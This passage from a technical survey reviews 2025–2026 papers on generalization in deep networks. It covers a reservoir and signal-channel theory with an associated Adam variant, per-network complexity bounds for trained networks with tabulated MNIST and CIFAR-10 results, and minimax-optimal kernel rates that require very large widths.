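Two papers from May 2026 do not assume lazy training, while two from June do. The first of the May papers, *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, analyses the network's predictions rather than its weights. Let e(t) be the vector of training errors at time t, J the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's outputs at the training inputs, and J_Q the same matrix for some test inputs. Under gradient flow with a squared loss, the training predictions change at the rate (1/n)JJᵀe and the test predictions at the rate (1/n)J_QJᵀe. Both rates depend on the errors only through Jᵀe, so a pattern of errors that makes this product zero throughout training affects no training or test prediction.

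The paper calls the set of all such patterns the reservoir and the remaining directions the signal channel. The result requires the network's outputs to be twice differentiable in the weights, which fails for ReLU networks at their kinks. It needs no assumption about the network's width, the data distribution or how far the kernel moves.

The paper attributes benign overfitting to noise that sits in the reservoir when the network interpolates. But it defines the reservoir as containing only patterns that training does not reduce at all. If the network fits every label exactly, training has reduced the whole error vector to zero, including the label noise, so that vector lies entirely in the signal channel. The invisibility result applies to noise the network has not fitted.

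In the two-cluster example, complete training empties the reservoir. The fitted noise is still harmless, because a new point is equally similar to every training point in its cluster. Fitted noise does harm with a Laplacian kernel in one dimension.

The paper explains noise in the signal channel by a different mechanism, which relies on minibatches. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way in every batch, so its effect on test predictions grows in proportion to the training time T. The random part of each batch's gradient pushes in varying directions, so its effect grows only like √(ηT/b), where η is the step size and b is the batch size. Label noise also contributes a steady push, because the same wrong labels recur, but the theorem limits its effect to order T/√n. This part assumes that replacing two training examples changes the relevant gradients by only about 1/n, a stability condition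 like the one that weakens over long training in Chen and colleagues' bound.

A further theorem states that, for the squared loss, the change in the test predictions is an exact linear function of the change in the training predictions. If the kernel stays fixed, this function is ordinary kernel regression. In an experiment, the tangent kernel moved by up to 4.8 times its initial size and was still 2.4 times its initial size from its starting point at the end, far outside lazy training. The linear function, computed numerically, predicted the test changes with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165. Building the function requires the gradients at the test inputs along the whole training path, and by then the trained network can be run on those inputs directly. Like the loss path formula, the theorem can't be used to forecast a run that hasn't been completed.

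The theory leads to a testable training rule. The square of the average of b gradients overestimates the square of the true gradient, because noise also contributes to it. Averaging the products of gradients from different examples removes this bias and gives μₖ² − σₖ²/(b − 1) for parameter k, where μₖ and σₖ² are the mean and variance of that parameter's gradient over the batch. The rule updates a parameter only when this number is positive. With 65 examples and a standard deviation of 0.8, the mean gradient must exceed 0.1 in magnitude.

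The researchers added the rule to the Adam optimiser and tested it on an arithmetic task that networks typically memorise long before they generalise. With the rule, a small transformer reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for standard Adam. The researchers also fine-tuned a language model on preferences between pairs of answers, after reversing 30% of the preferences, and the rule raised accuracy from 0.566 to 0.641. These gains support the rule, but they are weaker evidence for the account of the two channels, because the rule follows from the leave-one-out idea alone.

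### A complexity for each trained network

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each trained network its own complexity instead of bounding a class by its worst member. Before seeing the data, one spreads a probability distribution π, called a prior, over all networks. The complexity of a network f at resolution ε is ln(1/π(B)), where B is the set of networks whose losses differ from those of f by at most ε, in a root-mean-square sense. A network that sits among many near-equivalents has a low complexity. Up to a constant and a small confidence term, the gap is at most

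ε + √( ln(1/π(B)) / n ),

for every network at once and for the best choice of ε.

For a linear predictor on fixed features, the complexity is the sum of ½ ln(8R²λₖ/(nε²)) over the directions with λₖR² ≥ nε²/2, where R is the limit on the norm and λₖ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. In the two-cluster example, the best resolution ε is the smallest one at which the 998 directions with eigenvalue 0.2 drop out of the sum. The two remaining directions have a total complexity of 9.

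| Labels | Squared norm R² | Best ε | ε + √(9/n) | Norm term of the margin bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.50 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 25 flipped per cluster | 952 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1.95 |
| Random (average) | 4,990 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 4.47 |

These values omit the unspecified constant, so they are not guarantees, but they show the benefit of a coarse resolution. At a resolution of 0.62, the many small spikes that fit the flipped labels no longer count as separate directions, although their total size still determines ε.

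For a deep network, Li and Xu apply a similar count to each layer. Their informal version of the bound is

gap ≲ √( (1/n) Σ_l (d_l + d_{l−1}) · D_{l−1} ),

where d_l is the width of layer l and D_{l−1} is the effective dimension of the features that the trained network feeds into it. The feature matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel matrix of those features, so the bound again comes from kernel spectra, now one per layer and all taken after training. Since the learned features depend on the data and the prior may not, the proof needs a prior that covers every possible set of leading directions. The term d_{l−1} is the price of that covering.

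The theorem covers fully connected networks of any width. The activation functions may not change faster than their input, the weights must lie in a ball of fixed radius, and the loss must be bounded and change at a limited rate. The theorem does not assume lazy training or a particular training algorithm. But its main version depends on the average behaviour of the features over the whole distribution, which cannot be computed from the training set.

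A second version uses only the training features. It assumes that directions with little variation in the training set also have little variation in the population, and that in the other directions the population variation is at most a constant times the sample variation. Li and Xu leave proving that learned features satisfy this condition as an open problem. As is usual with a kernel chosen from the data, the difficulty is that features may look simpler on the examples used to learn them than on others.

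The experiments compare the computed complexity with the true gap, which is the test error rate minus the training error rate. The last column below shows the square root of the ratio of the complexity to the number of training images (60,000 for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10).

| Network | True gap | Complexity | √(complexity/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 0.0205 | 64.3 million | 33 |
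| MNIST, width 1,024 | 0.0215 | 52.7 million | 30 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 0.0210 | 48.0 million | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.0752 | 8.8 million | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 0.0695 | 10.0 million | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.0637 | 5.2 million | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.0576 | 2.6 million | 7 |

Every value in the last column is far above 1, so the bound is vacuous for all these networks even without its constant. The complexity does fall as the networks grow, because larger networks compress their features more. A bound based on the number of parameters rises instead. In the widest MNIST network, the last few layers use only 12 to 14 of 4,096 available directions.

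The complexity roughly follows the gap on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the gap shows no trend across widths, so the steady fall in complexity does not explain any difference in performance. The theorem as stated does not cover the ResNets, because they are not fully connected.

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) used the same compression in the weights in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, proving bounds that improve when the weight matrices have low rank.

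### Optimal kernel rates for finite networks

The two June papers, both by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), are about how wide a deep network must be to predict as well as the best kernel methods. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* covers ReLU networks, and *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* covers networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. Both papers cover regression with the squared loss, inputs of length 1 and labels between −1 and 1.

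Two numbers describe the difficulty of the problem. The first, β, measures how smooth the target is under the infinite-width tangent kernel, and β = 1/2 means that the target lies in the kernel's RKHS. The second, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures the richness of the kernel, whose eigenvalues fall roughly as i^(−1/γ). If 2β + γ > 1 and n is large enough, the excess loss of the trained network falls as

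n^(−2β/(2β+γ)),

up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this rate for all targets of the given smoothness. With β = 1/2 and γ = 1 the rate is n^(−1/2), and with β = 1 and γ = 1/2 it is n^(−4/5).

The proofs replace the trained network with its linear approximation, then with gradient descent on the finite network's kernel, and finally with gradient descent on the infinite-width kernel, for which the rate was already known. The last replacement is new. In a two-layer network, the finite kernel is an average of independent contributions from the hidden units, which makes it easy to analyse. In a deep network, each unit's gradient depends on the other layers, so the papers compare the finite and infinite-width kernels directly. If two kernels differ by at most κ at every pair of inputs, their predictors after T steps of size η differ by at most a constant times (ηT)²κ.

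Smooth networks can be narrower because the distance between the finite and infinite kernels shrinks like m^(−1/2) with the width m for smooth activations, while the ReLU proof gives only m^(−1/6). For gradient descent with β = 1/2 and γ = 1, the theorem for smooth activations requires a width of order C^L·d·n^(5/2) for L layers and n examples, where C is a constant that depends on the activation function. For 1,000 examples, n^(5/2) is about 32 million. When training uses one example at a time, this factor becomes n³, or one billion.

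The ReLU theorem requires a width of at least order L¹⁴·n^(15/2), which is about 10²⁹ for three layers and 1,000 examples. This width grows polynomially with depth, while C^L grows exponentially, so the ReLU result is better for very deep networks. Both theorems require widths as impractical as those Zhu calculated for a two-layer network.

Zhou and colleagues ran a small experiment with inputs on a sphere in five dimensions and networks of width 64 to 512. The wider networks stayed closer to kernel gradient descent, and their test errors approached the kernel's, so the approximation can hold at widths far smaller than the theorem requires. They state that their analysis covers only networks that stay close to their linear approximation, and they leave substantial feature learning as an open problem. The ReLU paper has the same restriction.

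The rates also rely on early stopping. With β = 1/2 and γ = 1, gradient descent uses a constant step size and runs for about √n steps, or 32 steps for 1,000 examples. Training therefore ends long before the network fits noisy labels, so the theorems do not apply to interpolating networks.

The starting weights restrict the results further. Both papers make the initial output zero by giving the last hidden layer two identical halves with opposite output weights. Zhou and colleagues note that the gradients of the earlier layers then cancel at the start, so only the last hidden layer contributes to the tangent kernel. In the limit, such a network trains its last hidden layer on top of random, almost unchanged features. The rates hold for deep networks, but they cannot show any advantage from learning the earlier layers.
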